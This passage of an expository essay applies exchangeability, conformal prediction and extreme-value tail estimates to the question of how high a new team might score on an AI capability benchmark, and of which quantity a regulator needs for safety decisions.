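If a thirteenth team tries the benchmark and is exchangeable with the first twelve, its chance of beating them all is 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent, whatever the shape of the tail.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Here, this means that before anyone sees the results, each team is equally likely to finish in any of the thirteen places, so the thirteenth team has a 1 in 13 chance of coming first. Ties can only reduce its chance of beating everyone outright.

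Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. The argument still works if all the teams' scores fall together because they answer the same unusually hard questions. If m more teams of the same kind take part, the chance that at least one of them beats all of the first twelve is m/(12 + m), which is a half for twelve more teams.

The 1 in 13 is an average over studies. The best of the first twelve scores will be hard to beat in some studies and easier in others. If the scores are independent draws, the true chance of beating that best score lies between 0.4 and 22 percent in nine studies out of ten. The 1 in 13 also doesn't measure how far above 78 a model that beats it might score.

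A team with more resources breaks exchangeability, because it is more likely than the others to come first. Suppose the thirteenth team makes five independent attempts, each as likely to score well as another team's single attempt, and submits the best. Five of the 17 attempts are then its own, so its chance of coming first is 5 in 17, or 29 percent. A team that reads the other twelve reports before starting also has an advantage, but it is harder to calculate.

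*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting error using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the first twelve scores are independent draws from one distribution and the newcomer's distribution is a distance d from it, the newcomer's chance of winning is at most 1/13 + d. If d is 0.3, this bound is about 38 percent. The regulator would still have to guess d, because the twelve scores contain no information about a team with ten times the budget.

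### Adding a tail to the guarantee

Conformal prediction turns this ranking argument into prediction intervals. For the twelve teams, it gives 78 as an upper bound on the next score with 12/13, or 92 percent, confidence. At any higher confidence level the bound is infinite. A finite bound at 99 percent requires at least 99 teams.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) extends the bound with a GPD. To get 99 percent confidence, the method can estimate the 99.5th percentile and use the upper end of a 99.5 percent confidence interval for it as the bound. The new observation has a 99.5 percent chance of falling below the true percentile, and the bound has at least a 99.5 percent chance of being above that percentile. Multiplying the two gives 99 percent.

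In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 observations, the GPD's estimate of the percentile alone often gave a bound that was too low. Adding the confidence interval mostly fixed this, but often made the bound higher than necessary. Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data to set the bounds and 38 years to test them. At 99.99 percent confidence, the ordinary conformal bound was infinite, while theirs was finite and met the target. But the flow would be expected to exceed a correct bound on only 1.4 days of the test period, so the test was weak at that level.

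The extension loses the main advantage of the ranking argument, which is that it works for any sample size and any distribution. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no method can guarantee a bound beyond the data without further assumptions. For the twelve scores, their method at 99 percent confidence gives a bound above 100 even if we rule out shape parameters below −1, so it doesn't improve on the cap of 100.

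### The most capable user

A defender of endpoints can reply that safety decisions often depend on the most capable user, not the 99th percentile of past teams. If 10,000 groups with the same range of skills as the twelve teams get access to a model, about 100 of them will exceed the 99th percentile. That percentile therefore gives little assurance of safety if one success is enough to cause a disaster.

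One answer is to choose the percentile according to the number of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* forecasts the worst of n queries as the level that 1/n of all queries exceed. It uses 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability of a harmful answer was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for a rare event, but far too imprecise for deciding whether a score could reach 85 or 95.

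The level that one attempt in n exceeds is also not a safe upper bound for the best of n, because for large n there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one attempt exceeds it. To be 95 percent sure that none of 100 new teams will exceed a score, a regulator needs the level that about 1 in 2,000 teams would exceed. With ξ = −0.2, that level is about 88.5, compared with 83.2 for the level that 1 in 100 would exceed.

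As the number of users grows, this approach loses its advantage. For 10,000 groups, the relevant level is the 99.99th percentile, which ranges from 78 to 110 in the earlier table. This percentile depends on the shape almost as much as the endpoint does, because it is nearly as far beyond the data.

The endpoint also has the advantage of not depending on how many weak teams take part. If twelve more teams had all scored below 45, the share above 70 would fall from 5/12 to 5/24. With ξ = −0.2, the estimated 99th percentile would then drop from 83.2 to 81.4, even though the model and the best teams had not changed. The endpoint would stay at 95. Anyone who uses a high quantile therefore has to specify which teams count, including the weak ones.

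The right quantity depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know how likely one more team of the same kind is to set a new record can use the 1 in 13 chance. To forecast what a well-run effort might achieve, the regulator can use the 99th percentile, the score that only one such team in a hundred would exceed. For a release to a known number of users, the relevant quantity is the likely best score among that many attempts. The endpoint is the right quantity only if the regulator needs a score that no team from that population could ever exceed, however many tried.
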